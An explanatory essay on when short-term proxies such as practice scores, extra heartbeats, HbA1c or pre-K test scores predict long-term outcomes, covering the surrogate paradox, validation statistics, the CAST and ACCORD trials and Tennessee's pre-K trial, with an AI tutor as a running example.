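# Short-term proxies for long-term outcomes when AI teaches, treats or advises people

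## What a short-term proxy is and how it can mislead

A short-term proxy is a measure taken soon after an intervention that stands in for a later outcome. For example, an AI tutor might be helping a thirteen-year-old with linear equations. When she gets stuck, it can show her the next line of the working or ask a question that points her toward it. Her practice score will be available that evening, but the outcome that matters is whether she can set up and solve an equation by herself in two years, which nobody can measure yet.

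The practice score is the proxy, and her ability in two years is the long-run outcome, the result that matters in itself. Elsewhere the long-run outcome may be survival, recovery or adult earnings. Medical researchers and statisticians call a proxy a surrogate when they use it to judge whether a treatment works. Much of the theory comes from drug trials, where waiting is expensive. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that in one type of early breast cancer, it takes about six years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die and about thirteen years for a fifth to die, so a trial that counts relapses as well as deaths can finish in half the time.

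The most reliable way to measure the effect of a hint style is a randomised trial, which assigns pupils to hint styles at random so that the two groups differ, chance aside, only in their hints. The difference the hints make to average results is the treatment effect. Researchers often express it in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of a measure in a population, so they can compare a 20-point quiz with a 100-point exam. If practice scores have an SD of 10 points, a hint style that adds 4 points has an effect of 0.4 SD, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to above roughly two-thirds of it.

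### Predicting, causing and predicting an effect

Suppose the tutor's developers go through old records and find that pupils with high practice scores did well in exams two years later. The proxy predicts the outcome, which is useful for spotting who needs help, but this doesn't establish that the proxy causes the outcome. A quiet room and an interested parent may improve both practice scores and exam results, so raising the practice score of a pupil who has neither might not improve her exam results.

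Even if fluency in practice causes later ability, the developers cannot choose a hint style on that basis, because hints may affect a pupil in ways other than raising her score. To choose one, they need to know whether a treatment's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the long-term outcome. The direct evidence for this is trial-level association, meaning how well effects on the proxy predict effects on the long-term outcome across many trials.

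A proxy can predict patients' outcomes well but predict a treatment's effect on those outcomes poorly. Buyse and colleagues cite an analysis of twelve breast cancer trials in which patients whose tumour had disappeared by the time of surgery had less than half the rate of relapse and other serious events that other patients had. Yet the trial-level R², which measures how well treatment effects on the proxy predict effects on the outcome, was 0.03 on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A doctor could use the disappearance of a patient's tumour to tell her how she was likely to fare, but comparing how often two drugs made tumours disappear would reveal almost nothing about which drug would keep more patients well.

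A proxy can have a strong trial-level association with the outcome without causing it. Buyse and colleagues consider such an association good enough for prediction, but they warn that it may not hold for a drug that works by a new mechanism.

### The surrogacy condition and comparability

Most developers will not have a collection of finished trials to consult, so they have to argue from assumptions. The best known of these comes from Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. He wanted a proxy for which testing whether a treatment affects the proxy would also be a valid test of whether it affects the long-term outcome. To ensure this, he required that once the proxy is known, knowing who was treated does not improve the prediction of the long-term outcome. This is now called the surrogacy condition.

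Write W for the treatment (1 for the new hint style, 0 for the old), S for the proxy, Y for the long-run outcome and X for whatever the developers knew beforehand, such as last year's marks. In the form that Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use, the condition is

Y ⊥ W | S, X

which reads "Y is independent of W, given S and X". For averages it implies that, at every value s of the proxy and x of the background,

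E[Y | S = s, X = x, W = 1] = E[Y | S = s, X = x, W = 0].

Suppose two pupils had the same marks last year and got the same practice score tonight, but the tutor showed one the worked steps and asked the other leading questions. The condition holds if pupils like the first have the same prospects two years later as pupils like the second. That looks doubtful, because the tutor may have done some of the work behind the first pupil's score. Athey and colleagues raise a similar concern about schools, where smaller classes may increase later earnings through skills that test scores don't measure.

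Prentice argued that a proxy can be valid only for a particular set of treatments. Blood pressure readings may stand in for heart disease when a trial compares two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when it compares two drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking histories might stand in for lung cancer when comparing educational programmes, but they would be useless for comparing pills meant to prevent the disease. By the same reasoning, a practice score that ranks two sets of worksheets correctly may fail when one of the options supplies answers.

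The second assumption, comparability, is that the link between proxy and long-run outcome is the same in the new setting as in the data from which the developers learned it. Tonight's pupils have no later ability to measure yet, so the developers must learn the link between score and later ability from older records. That link may be different if the older pupils practised on paper, with a teacher walking between the desks. Athey and colleagues observe that researchers rarely state this assumption formally, although the whole calculation depends on it.

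They also point out that the surrogacy condition has no testable implications when the new trial contains only the proxy and the old records do not show who received the treatment. So however many practice scores the developers collect, they are relying on judgement or on earlier trials that measured the long-term outcome.

### The surrogate paradox, with numbers

Here is what can happen when the condition fails. The figures are invented. Showing each step raises the practice score by 0.4 SD, and each SD of practice score adds 0.5 SD to later ability. So the developers predict

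0.4 × 0.5 = +0.2 SD.

But pupils who see every step get less practice at being stuck and finding a way out. That costs them 0.3 SD of later ability, along a path that never touches the practice score. The true effect is

0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 SD.

The developers' data were accurate. Practice scores rose, and higher scores do lead to better algebra later, but the pupils still end up worse off than if the tutor had not changed its hints. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a proxy that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. Among pupils with equal practice scores, those who saw the steps would be 0.3 SD behind two years later, a gap that the surrogacy condition excludes.

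A proxy can also mislead when the hints affect later ability only through practice scores. Suppose that raising practice scores by 1 SD raises later ability by only 0.1 SD, but old records show a slope of 0.5 because diligent pupils do well both in practice and later. The new hints raise practice scores by 0.4 SD, so the developers again predict a gain of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 SD in later ability. The actual gain is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 SD, a fifth of what they predicted. If the hints also make lessons longer or duller, they are probably not worth using.

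The surrogacy condition fails here too, though less visibly. A pupil who scores 70 with generous hints is, on average, less diligent than one who scores 70 without them. The hints raised her score by 0.4 SD without making her more diligent. Diligence accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 slope, so at equal scores the pupils with hints end up 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 SD lower on the long-term outcome. Subtracting that from the predicted gain of 0.2 SD leaves the actual gain of 0.04 SD. If the causal slope had been −0.1, the hints would have done a small harm that could not be seen in the same records.

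*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the paradox more strictly. Under its definition, the treatment raises the proxy on average and raising the proxy improves the outcome on average, yet the treatment harms the outcome. This can happen even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy and nothing else influences both proxy and outcome. In a made-up example, pupils who score 6 or more out of 10 will manage algebra in two years, and pupils who score 4 will not. Under the old hints, 10 pupils in 100 score 4, 80 score 6 and 10 score 10, for an average of 6.2. The new hints help the strong pupils but confuse the weak ones, so 40 score 4, 10 score 6 and 50 score 10. The average rises to 7.2, but the number who will manage algebra falls from 90 to 60. Developers would have missed this if they looked only at the average score, but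 would have caught it if they had converted each score into expected later ability before averaging.

### Five ways a proxy fails

Most failures come down to one of these, sometimes to several at once:

1. The treatment affects the outcome by a path that bypasses the proxy.
2. A shared cause, such as diligence, makes the proxy and the outcome move together.
3. The link between proxy and outcome changes in a new population or under a new intervention.
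4. The effect decays after the intervention ends, or the other group catches up.
5. The measure itself changes meaning, as a practice score does once pupils click through hints to get the answer.

Even a fully causal proxy can fail to predict the long-term outcome if people who do badly early on later catch up. Buyse and colleagues describe doctors who respond to a poor early result with more aggressive treatment. If the extra treatment works, patients who started on the weaker drug live as long as the others. They call this arguably the most important reason why effects on a proxy fail to predict effects on survival. Similarly, a teacher who gives extra lessons to students with low practice scores could erase the difference between them and their classmates, even though the scores were accurate.

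The link between a proxy and a long-term outcome can also weaken over time. In advanced bowel cancer, a treatment's effect on the time until the disease worsened used to predict its effect on survival almost perfectly, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. By then, patients had more options for further treatment.

The method of Athey and colleagues relies on the assumption that the proxy measures the same thing in the old records as in the new trial. Sometimes the problem arises earlier, in deciding what to count. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, asked whether a laboratory marker should show benefit by the size of its change, by a return to normal levels, or by the share of patients who reach a target. She warned that the apparent size of the benefit may depend heavily on that choice. Developers of an AI tutor must likewise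 choose between measuring points gained and counting the pupils who pass.

### Missing a real benefit

The proxies in all the examples so far made the treatment look better than it was, but a proxy can also make a treatment look worse. Ellenberg's example is interferon gamma, a drug for a rare immune disorder. It protected patients from serious infections, but the laboratory markers that were supposed to explain its benefit did not change, so the drug would have looked worthless to anyone who judged it by those markers alone.

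Suppose the tutor's leading questions lower tonight's score by 0.1 SD but also raise later ability by 0.2 SD in a way the score doesn't capture. Using the earlier slope of 0.5, the developers predict a change of −0.05 SD in later ability and drop the leading questions. The true effect is −0.05 + 0.2 = +0.15 SD.

Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) note in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that researchers generally worry less about missing a benefit than about approving something useless or harmful. That ranking makes sense for a dangerous drug. It is less obvious for hint styles, because their harms are usually modest, and if developers drop a helpful style on the first evening, they may never run the two-year follow-up that would correct the mistake. Waiting for later data can also do harm. Ellenberg weighed the risk of acting on early data against the loss to current patients who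 go without a treatment that works.

### What rules the paradox out

Statisticians have found several sets of conditions under which a gain on the proxy rules out average harm to the long-term outcome. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) restates one set, which compares whole distributions and not just averages. For the tutor, this set has three conditions. First, among pupils on the same hint style, those with higher practice scores must be more likely to reach any given level of later ability. Second, pupils on the new style must be at least as likely as those on the old one to score above any given mark in practice. Third, among pupils with the same practice score, those on the new style must be at least as likely as those on the old one to reach any given level of later ability.

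The requirement about pupils with equal scores is weaker than the surrogacy condition because it allows a bypass that does no harm. The first worked example fails this requirement because there is a 0.3 SD gap at equal scores. The example with the 100 pupils fails the requirement about marks because the new hints push 30 more pupils down to a score of 4.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as Hsiao and colleagues stress, so a violation does not prove harm. In the diligence example, there is a gap of 0.16 SD at equal scores, yet the pupils still gain 0.04 SD. The larger difficulty is checking the conditions. Tonight's scores can show whether the new style shifts the whole range upward, but the other conditions involve later ability, which developers can examine only in an earlier study. A finding of no violation there applies to the new pupils only if the link between scores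 and later ability has stayed the same.

Hsiao and colleagues therefore calculate how much the link between proxy and outcome would have to differ from the old study before the predicted benefit became a harm. In the first example, the predicted benefit was 0.2 SD, so a hidden harm larger than that would reverse it, and a developer can at least argue about whether a harm of that size is plausible. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, build caution into the estimate by rating a proxy on its worst case among the possibilities that the data leave open. When the data cannot rule out that the proxy predicts in the wrong direction, the rating falls toward zero, which amounts to ignoring the proxy.

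*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of eye measurements as proxies, repeats three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that people can use to judge a proxy without statistics. Could the treatment do harm without acting through the proxy? Could a shared cause explain why the proxy and the outcome go together? Could the treatment change the proxy in some people while the outcome depends on the proxy only in others? Answering "probably not" to all three justifies more confidence in the proxy, though each answer is still a judgement.

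All of this concerns average effects, which can hide harm to the individual pupil a tutor is teaching. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which the surrogacy condition holds, the treatment worsens nobody's proxy, and a better proxy harms nobody. The treatment helps on average, with 3 more people in every 100 doing well, but it also turns a good outcome into a bad one for 23.5 percent of people. Even a randomised trial that measured the long-run outcome could not, in general, determine that percentage, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment.

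## Heart-rhythm drugs and blood-sugar targets: proxies in medicine

In 1989, cardiologists found a real surrogate paradox, unlike the invented example of the hint style that raised practice scores and lowered later ability. Their proxy was a count of extra heartbeats, and the long-term outcome was survival.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have premature beats, in which the lower chambers of the heart contract too early. These often cause no symptoms, but people who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, between 8 and 15 percent of people who recovered from a heart attack died in the following year, about half of them suddenly and presumably because the heart's rhythm had failed. Several drugs could get rid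 of the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent some of these deaths.

Many doctors were already prescribing on that basis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, wrote that the drugs had also become very popular for suppressing benign extra beats, and that advertisements played down the risk that the drugs themselves could disturb the rhythm. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other when the trial's first results came out.

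Earlier trials gave this practice little support. Beta-blockers were the only rhythm drugs that had reduced deaths after a heart attack, and they also affect the heart in many other ways. Trials of the other drugs may have missed a benefit, since most were small, had not selected patients with frequent extra beats and may have used the wrong doses. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) therefore ran a pilot study with 500 patients. It showed that doctors could recruit suitable patients, adjust their doses and keep them on the drugs, but it was too small to measure an effect on deaths.

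The full trial, known as CAST, began enrolling in 1987. According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients needed at least six premature beats an hour on a portable heart recording. They also needed an ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) of 55 percent or less, or 40 percent or less if their heart attack was over 90 days ago. Each patient then tried the drugs in an open stage. Only those whose premature beats fell by at least 80 percent and whose short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90 percent were then randomised to an active drug or a placebo. The open stage had enrolled 2,309 patients by the end of March 1989, and 1,727 of them had been randomised.

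This design favoured the proxy, because doctors randomised only patients in whom the drugs had already corrected it. Even so, the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) shows that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent), or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989.

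In the final count, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Disturbed heart rhythms killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, and other heart problems killed 17 and 5. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in the two groups, so doctors watching for side effects would have had little warning of the extra deaths.

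The investigators kept testing a third drug, moricizine, in patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias. In the first two weeks, 17 of the 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not take it. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators also ended this part early, because more patients on moricizine had died early and the trial was unlikely ever to show a long-term benefit.

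### Why the drugs killed

Encainide and flecainide slow the electrical signal that makes the heart muscle contract. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) describes what probably went wrong. In muscle that is short of blood, the signal already travels unevenly, and the drug slows it further. Some patches then block the signal while others let it through late, so it can loop back into muscle that has already recovered and set off another contraction. The loop can repeat until the heart no longer pumps properly.

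Experiments on dogs support this account. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports that flecainide disturbed the heart rhythm of dogs with a newly blocked artery at the blood levels doctors aim for in patients, usually by causing fibrillation, in which the chambers quiver instead of pumping. In dogs whose heart attack had healed, the drug disturbed the rhythm only at about 20 times that concentration.

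Evidence from the trial itself supports this. In *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues (1991) separated patients by whether their heart attack had left a mark called a Q wave on the heart tracing. Karakasis and colleagues take its absence as a likely sign that some heart muscle was still short of blood. The drugs multiplied the rate of death and cardiac arrest by 8.7 among patients without a Q wave, compared with 1.7 among the others. The 8.7 is imprecise because only 1 percent of the placebo patients in that group died or had an arrest. But in the open stage the drugs had suppressed extra beats about equally well in both groups, so the proxy did not show which patients were in more danger.

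CAST therefore involved two of the failures from the previous section. The drugs harmed patients in a way that the count of extra beats did not capture. Also, beta-blockers save lives, as Maloney noted, but apparently not by suppressing extra beats, so the beats may have been largely a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death.

The result of CAST can itself mislead doctors if they apply it to patients too different from those in the trial. Flecainide remains a standard treatment for atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the upper chambers, in people with otherwise healthy hearts. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have wrongly applied CAST to every kind of heart damage, although they concede that the evidence for using flecainide more widely comes mostly from observational studies.

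### Blood sugar and the heart

The usual proxy in diabetes is HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached. It reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. People with a high HbA1c have more heart disease, which suggests that lowering it should protect the heart.

The ACCORD trial tested how far to lower blood sugar by randomising more than 10,000 people with type 2 diabetes and other risks for heart disease to one of two targets. As NEJM Journal Watch reports, doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0 percent in the intensive group and between 7.0 and 7.9 percent in the standard group. After about three and a half years, 257 people in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The death rate was 22 percent higher in the intensive group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 to 46 percent, so the evidence of harm is weaker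 than in CAST. The main outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, occurred in 352 people in the intensive group and 371 in the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Nobody has established what caused the extra deaths. People in the intensive group were more likely to have dangerously low blood sugar and to gain over 10 kg, but few of the deaths were attributable to low blood sugar, and no single drug explained them. Cummings and Kritchevsky (2022), in *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials*, infer that intensive treatment must have done something harmful that HbA1c does not capture. ACCORD also shows how the link between a proxy and an outcome can change under a new intervention. Most people with an HbA1c below 6 percent don't have diabetes. Someone who reaches that level by taking several drugs still does, so there was little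 reason to expect the same prospects.

*Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) describes how American and European regulators approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999 and 2000, after short trials showed that it lowered blood glucose and HbA1c. Evidence about its effects on the heart came about ten years later, from pooled trials and from RECORD, a trial that followed 4,447 patients for six years. Adding rosiglitazone to standard drugs did not reduce cardiovascular risk. Although it lowered blood sugar, it put more patients in hospital with heart failure and may have caused more heart attacks. Regulators reassessed the drug, and it left the European market in 2010.

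Concern about rosiglitazone had already led the FDA to change its rules. It began to require trials that could rule out harm to the heart from drugs that lower HbA1c, as Schievink, Lambers Heerspink and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease*. That seems a sensible compromise, because a company could still use HbA1c to show that its drug controlled diabetes but had to check the most worrying harm directly.

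### Blood pressure and viral load

Lowering high blood pressure has no effect that a patient can feel, but doctors treat it as an achievement in itself. Ellenberg explains that they can do so because randomised trials had shown that drugs which lower blood pressure also reduce strokes and heart attacks. A new drug of this kind therefore only has to lower blood pressure to win approval. Before CAST, cardiologists knew that patients with more extra heartbeats died more often, but they had no comparable trials showing that reducing the extra beats with treatment also reduced deaths.

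The alternative was to require a stroke trial for each new pill. Few patients have a stroke in a given year, so each trial would have needed thousands of people and taken several years. Patients who could not tolerate the existing drugs would have had to wait for a new one that was very likely to help them.

Blood pressure can still be a misleading proxy. Schievink and colleagues cite aliskiren, which lowered blood pressure in a large trial but increased the risk of stroke. They also asked 74 regulators, academics and drug-company staff to rate several proxies from 1 to 5. Blood pressure as a proxy for heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death scored highest, at only 3.6. HbA1c scored 2.6 for the same outcomes.

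Doctors treating HIV needed a proxy more urgently, because AIDS was killing most of the people who developed it. They first chose the CD4 count, which measures a type of immune cell that the virus destroys. A low count is a well-documented sign of a poor outlook. But Ellenberg reports that in a large trial in infected people without symptoms, the drug zidovudine changed CD4 counts without affecting how many people became ill or died. She adds that CD4 measurements vary so much that small changes are hard to interpret.

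Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, was a much better proxy than the CD4 count. Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, describe a fall in viral load as a reliable predictor of slower progression and a lower risk of AIDS. This is probably partly because the virus causes the illness, while the CD4 count reflects only some of the damage. A drug can raise the count slightly for a while without controlling the virus, but a drug that stops the virus from multiplying acts on the cause. Such a drug can still have toxic side effects, so companies have always had to study safety even when viral-load results were good.

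If regulators had insisted on counting deaths, patients would have gone without effective drugs for years, and the results still might not have shown clearly how well each drug worked. Ellenberg points out that doctors changed a patient's treatment when the CD4 count fell, so many patients would no longer be on their original drug by the time anyone could compare deaths.

### How medicine validates a surrogate

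To validate a proxy, researchers collect randomised trials that measured both the proxy and the long-run outcome. They plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the proxy on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. Then they fit a line, giving larger trials more weight. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for.

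Bone density is a recent example of a successful proxy. Cummings and Kritchevsky describe trials of osteoporosis drugs that typically followed 5,000 to 10,000 women for three to five years. When researchers pooled the trials, the gain in hip bone density predicted the reduction in hip fractures with an R² of 0.73. A new trial that measures density instead of fractures might need only a few hundred women for two years. The FDA accepted bone density for this purpose on 19 December 2025, according to *Proxy Praxis* (2025), the opening essay of a series by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster drug development.

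Someone deciding on a new drug needs more than an R². They need to know how large an effect on the proxy has to be before they can expect a benefit. Suppose that past trials give this line, with all effects in SD and positive numbers meaning benefit:

outcome effect = 0.4 × proxy effect − 0.05

The −0.05 means that a drug with no effect on the proxy would, on average, do slight harm, perhaps through side effects. Trials do not fall exactly on the line, so suppose that the prediction error has an SD of 0.1. About 95 percent of new trials should then land within 1.96 × 0.1 = 0.196 of the prediction. For the bottom of that range to reach zero, the drug needs

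0.4 × proxy effect − 0.05 − 0.196 = 0,

proxy effect = 0.246 / 0.4 ≈ 0.62.

Statisticians call this the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the proxy that predicts a benefit with confidence. It is far above 0.125, where the line crosses zero. A drug with a proxy effect of 0.4 would have a predicted benefit of 0.11, with a range from about −0.09 to 0.31. If the errors follow a bell curve, the drug has about a 14 percent chance of doing harm. That risk might be acceptable for a fatal disease with no other treatments, but not for a mild one.

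Better evidence lowers the threshold. If the prediction error were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the threshold would be 0.37 instead of 0.62. The proxy effect in the new trial is also measured imprecisely, so a cautious analyst checks whether the lower end of its confidence interval is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.62, an estimated effect of 0.7 with an interval from 0.5 to 0.9 would not pass.

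R² can be a poor guide here because it depends on how much the past drugs varied in their effects on the proxy. With the same line and prediction error, R² is about 0.59 if those effects had an SD of 0.3, but only 0.14 if the SD was 0.1. The threshold is 0.62 in both cases. There is also no agreed R² above which a surrogate counts as valid.

A link validated in one disease or period also may not hold in another. According to the Institute for Progress, the time until the disease worsens is highly predictive of survival in advanced bowel cancer but has little validity as a proxy in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer partly on the basis of that measure, then withdrew the approval when follow-up trials showed no effect on survival. As noted earlier, even the link in bowel cancer has weakened over time.

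Sometimes trials show no link between a proxy and the outcome it stands for. Niacin raises HDL, or "good" cholesterol, and people with high HDL have less heart disease. By the end of 2009, American doctors were writing almost 700,000 niacin prescriptions a month. D'Andrea, Hey and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the Role of Niacin in Managing Cardiovascular Disease Outcomes*, found 119 trials of the drug, 102 of which had measured only proxies. In the 14 trials with enough data for a regression, the rise in HDL did not predict the effect on cardiovascular outcomes. But the regression was imprecise. For an extra 20 percent rise in HDL, the interval for the change in risk of cardiovascular events ran from a halving to an increase of more than 60 percent. Two large trials, with 29,087 patients in total, provide more convincing evidence. In them, adding niacin to statins, the standard cholesterol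 drugs, neither improved prevention nor reduced deaths.

### How well surrogates perform overall

Surrogates tend to make treatments look better than they are. Ciani and colleagues cite a comparison in which trials with a surrogate as their main outcome reported effects over 40 percent larger than trials that measured what happened to patients. The comparison used odds ratios, where 1 means no effect, and those from surrogate trials were 1.46 times as large. If patient-outcome trials gave an odds ratio of 1.2 in a treatment's favour, surrogate trials would give about 1.75. The confidence interval for the 1.46 figure runs from 1.05 to 2.04, so the true exaggeration could be anywhere from slight to about double.

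Even when a proxy is measured correctly, a drug's effect on it is usually larger than the drug's effect on survival, because the drug acts on the proxy more directly. It is therefore a mistake to treat the effect on the proxy as the benefit to the patient. A regression line corrects for this, since its slope converts one effect into the other, but many surrogates don't have one. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis linking effects on the surrogate to effects on patients. Of the other 15, only 3 showed consistently strong links.

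In a sample of 626 randomised trials from 2005 and 2006, 107 used a surrogate as the main outcome, but only about a third of those discussed whether anyone had validated it. Ciani and colleagues announced in 2022 that they would extend two widely used sets of reporting rules, SPIRIT for trial plans and CONSORT for trial results, to cover surrogates. They wanted researchers to state plainly that the main outcome is a surrogate, explain why they chose it and give the evidence that it is valid. The extensions came out in 2024 and make weak surrogates easier to spot.

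### Regulators' grades and the case for speed

The FDA sorts surrogates by the strength of the evidence for them. A candidate surrogate is one that researchers are still evaluating. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has strong biological or clinical support but lacks full proof that a treatment's effect on it predicts the effect on patients. A validated surrogate has that proof, at least in principle, and can support ordinary approval without a later trial to confirm the benefit.

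A surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit can support accelerated approval. The FDA created this route in 1992, at the height of the AIDS epidemic, for serious diseases without good treatments. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, the FDA can require that trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and it can withdraw approval by a faster procedure if the trial fails. Ayupova and colleagues explain that Europe's conditional authorisation lasts one year and that regulators renew it annually until the company has confirmed the benefit.

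Two drugs for Alzheimer's disease show how much depends on the confirmatory trial. Both clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, and would have been hard to tell apart by that effect alone. In 2021 the FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid, although amyloid-clearing drugs had not reliably slowed mental decline in several large trials. Three of the agency's advisers resigned, the public insurer Medicare restricted coverage of the drug, which was priced at $56,000 a year, and the maker later withdrew it. In 2023 the FDA approved lecanemab on the same proxy, then gave it full approval after confirmatory data supported the drug.

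Requiring confirmatory trials protects patients only if someone acts on a bad result. The Institute for Progress, which favours the use of surrogates, reports that when later trials fail to show that a cancer drug lengthens survival, the drug usually stays on the market and insurers keep paying for it.

The think tank defends surrogates by arguing that slow trials also lead to deaths, though less visibly. An extra year of testing can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars and uses up part of its patent, so companies avoid diseases in which benefits take a long time to appear. The think tank cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA relied on surrogates for 92 percent of approvals in blood cancers and 53 percent in solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment. Getting a drug to market one year sooner raises research spending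 by an estimated 7 to 23 percent, according to the study. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways that might attract money, and more spending is only a proxy for better treatment. Still, slow trials do real harm, which a regulator who looks only at failures like CAST would miss.

People's views of that trade-off depend partly on where they work. In the survey by Schievink and colleagues, drug-company staff were more willing than regulators or academics to accept a surrogate because an outcome trial would be too expensive. Company staff also ranked patients as the main beneficiaries of surrogates, while regulators and academics ranked the companies first.

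Critics and defenders of surrogates both want stronger validation. The Institute for Progress complains that the FDA demands a lot from new surrogates but rarely re-examines old ones that it accepted by precedent. The effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate began in 2013 and took twelve years, even though the necessary trials had already measured it. At the end of 2025, only four other surrogates were going through the same process.

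## Early schooling: test scores and later life

Medical researchers can check a surrogate by pooling dozens of trials, but researchers who study preschool have very few. More than 40 American states pay for pre-kindergarten (pre-K), a year of school for four-year-olds before kindergarten. Its supporters want children to start kindergarten better prepared, and they expect the advantage to last. Only one statewide programme, Tennessee's, has had a randomised trial with long follow-up.

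### The Tennessee trial

Tennessee's programme takes four-year-olds from low-income families for at least five and a half hours a day, five days a week. Each class has at most 20 children, a licensed teacher and an assistant. When the trial began, the programme met nine of the ten quality benchmarks of the National Institute for Early Education Research (NIEER), a research centre at Rutgers University.

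In 2009 and 2010, 79 of the programme's sites had more applicants than places. Researchers at Vanderbilt University shuffled each site's list of applicants, and the site offered places from the top down. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 2,990 children. The sites had offered places to 1,852 of them and left 1,138 on the waiting list.

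Not every family followed the draw. Of the children with an offer, 87 percent attended, but so did 34 percent of those on the waiting list, mostly because a place came free. Comparing the two groups as drawn therefore understates the effect of attending. In sixth grade, when children are 11 or 12, those with an offer scored 0.178 SD lower in maths. The offers had raised attendance by only 53 percentage points. If an offer made a difference only to children who attended because of it, the effect on those children was

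−0.178 / 0.53 ≈ −0.34 SD.

Durkin and colleagues, who use a slightly different multiplier, put it at −0.33.

State records contain no test scores before third grade, so the early results come from a smaller group of 1,076 children whose parents agreed to let the researchers test them every year. *A Randomized Control Trial of a Statewide Voluntary Prekindergarten Program* (Lipsey, Farran and Hofer, 2015) compares the 773 who attended the program with the 303 who did not. The table gives the estimated effect of attending, in standard deviations (SD).

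| End of | Consenting subsample, six tests combined | Full sample, state reading or English test | Full sample, state maths test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-K | +0.32 | | |
| Kindergarten | +0.02 | | |
| First grade | −0.04 | | |
| Second grade | −0.15 | | |
| Third grade | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| Fourth grade | | −0.29 | −0.37 |
| Fifth grade | | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| Sixth grade | | −0.28 | −0.40 |

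The state-test figures are weighted to match the children in the programme across Tennessee. Without the weights, the sixth-grade effects are −0.24 in English and −0.33 in maths. The fourth- and fifth-grade figures each cover only one of the two intakes, because the other scores were lost when the state's testing broke down, so changes from year to year are not very informative.

The Tennessee programme looked successful at the end of pre-K, when its gain in test scores was 0.32 SD. Lipsey and colleagues cite a review of 84 preschool programmes in which the average gain at that point was 0.35 SD, but only 0.16 SD for programmes since the 1980s. Kindergarten teachers, whom the researchers had not told which children had attended, rated the pre-K children 0.22 SD better prepared and 0.20 SD better at working independently and finishing tasks. By the end of first grade, teachers rated the pre-K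 children lower than the comparison children on both measures, and a year later the pre-K children's test scores were lower too.

Children with an offer also behaved worse at school. By the end of sixth grade, schools had recorded at least one disciplinary offence for 27.3 percent of them, compared with 23.4 percent of children without an offer. In sixth grade, 11.7 percent of children with an offer were in special education, compared with 8.4 percent of those without. About equal shares of the two groups had repeated a year.

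This resembles the surrogate paradox. Suppose that in old records, each extra SD on tests at the end of pre-K went with 0.5 SD more in sixth-grade maths. With that hypothetical slope, the state would have predicted a gain of 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16 SD. The actual effect was about −0.33 SD, so attending pre-K would have had to lower the children's maths scores by almost 0.5 SD in ways the early tests did not measure. Even if the early gain had no later benefit, a loss of about 0.33 SD would still need explaining.

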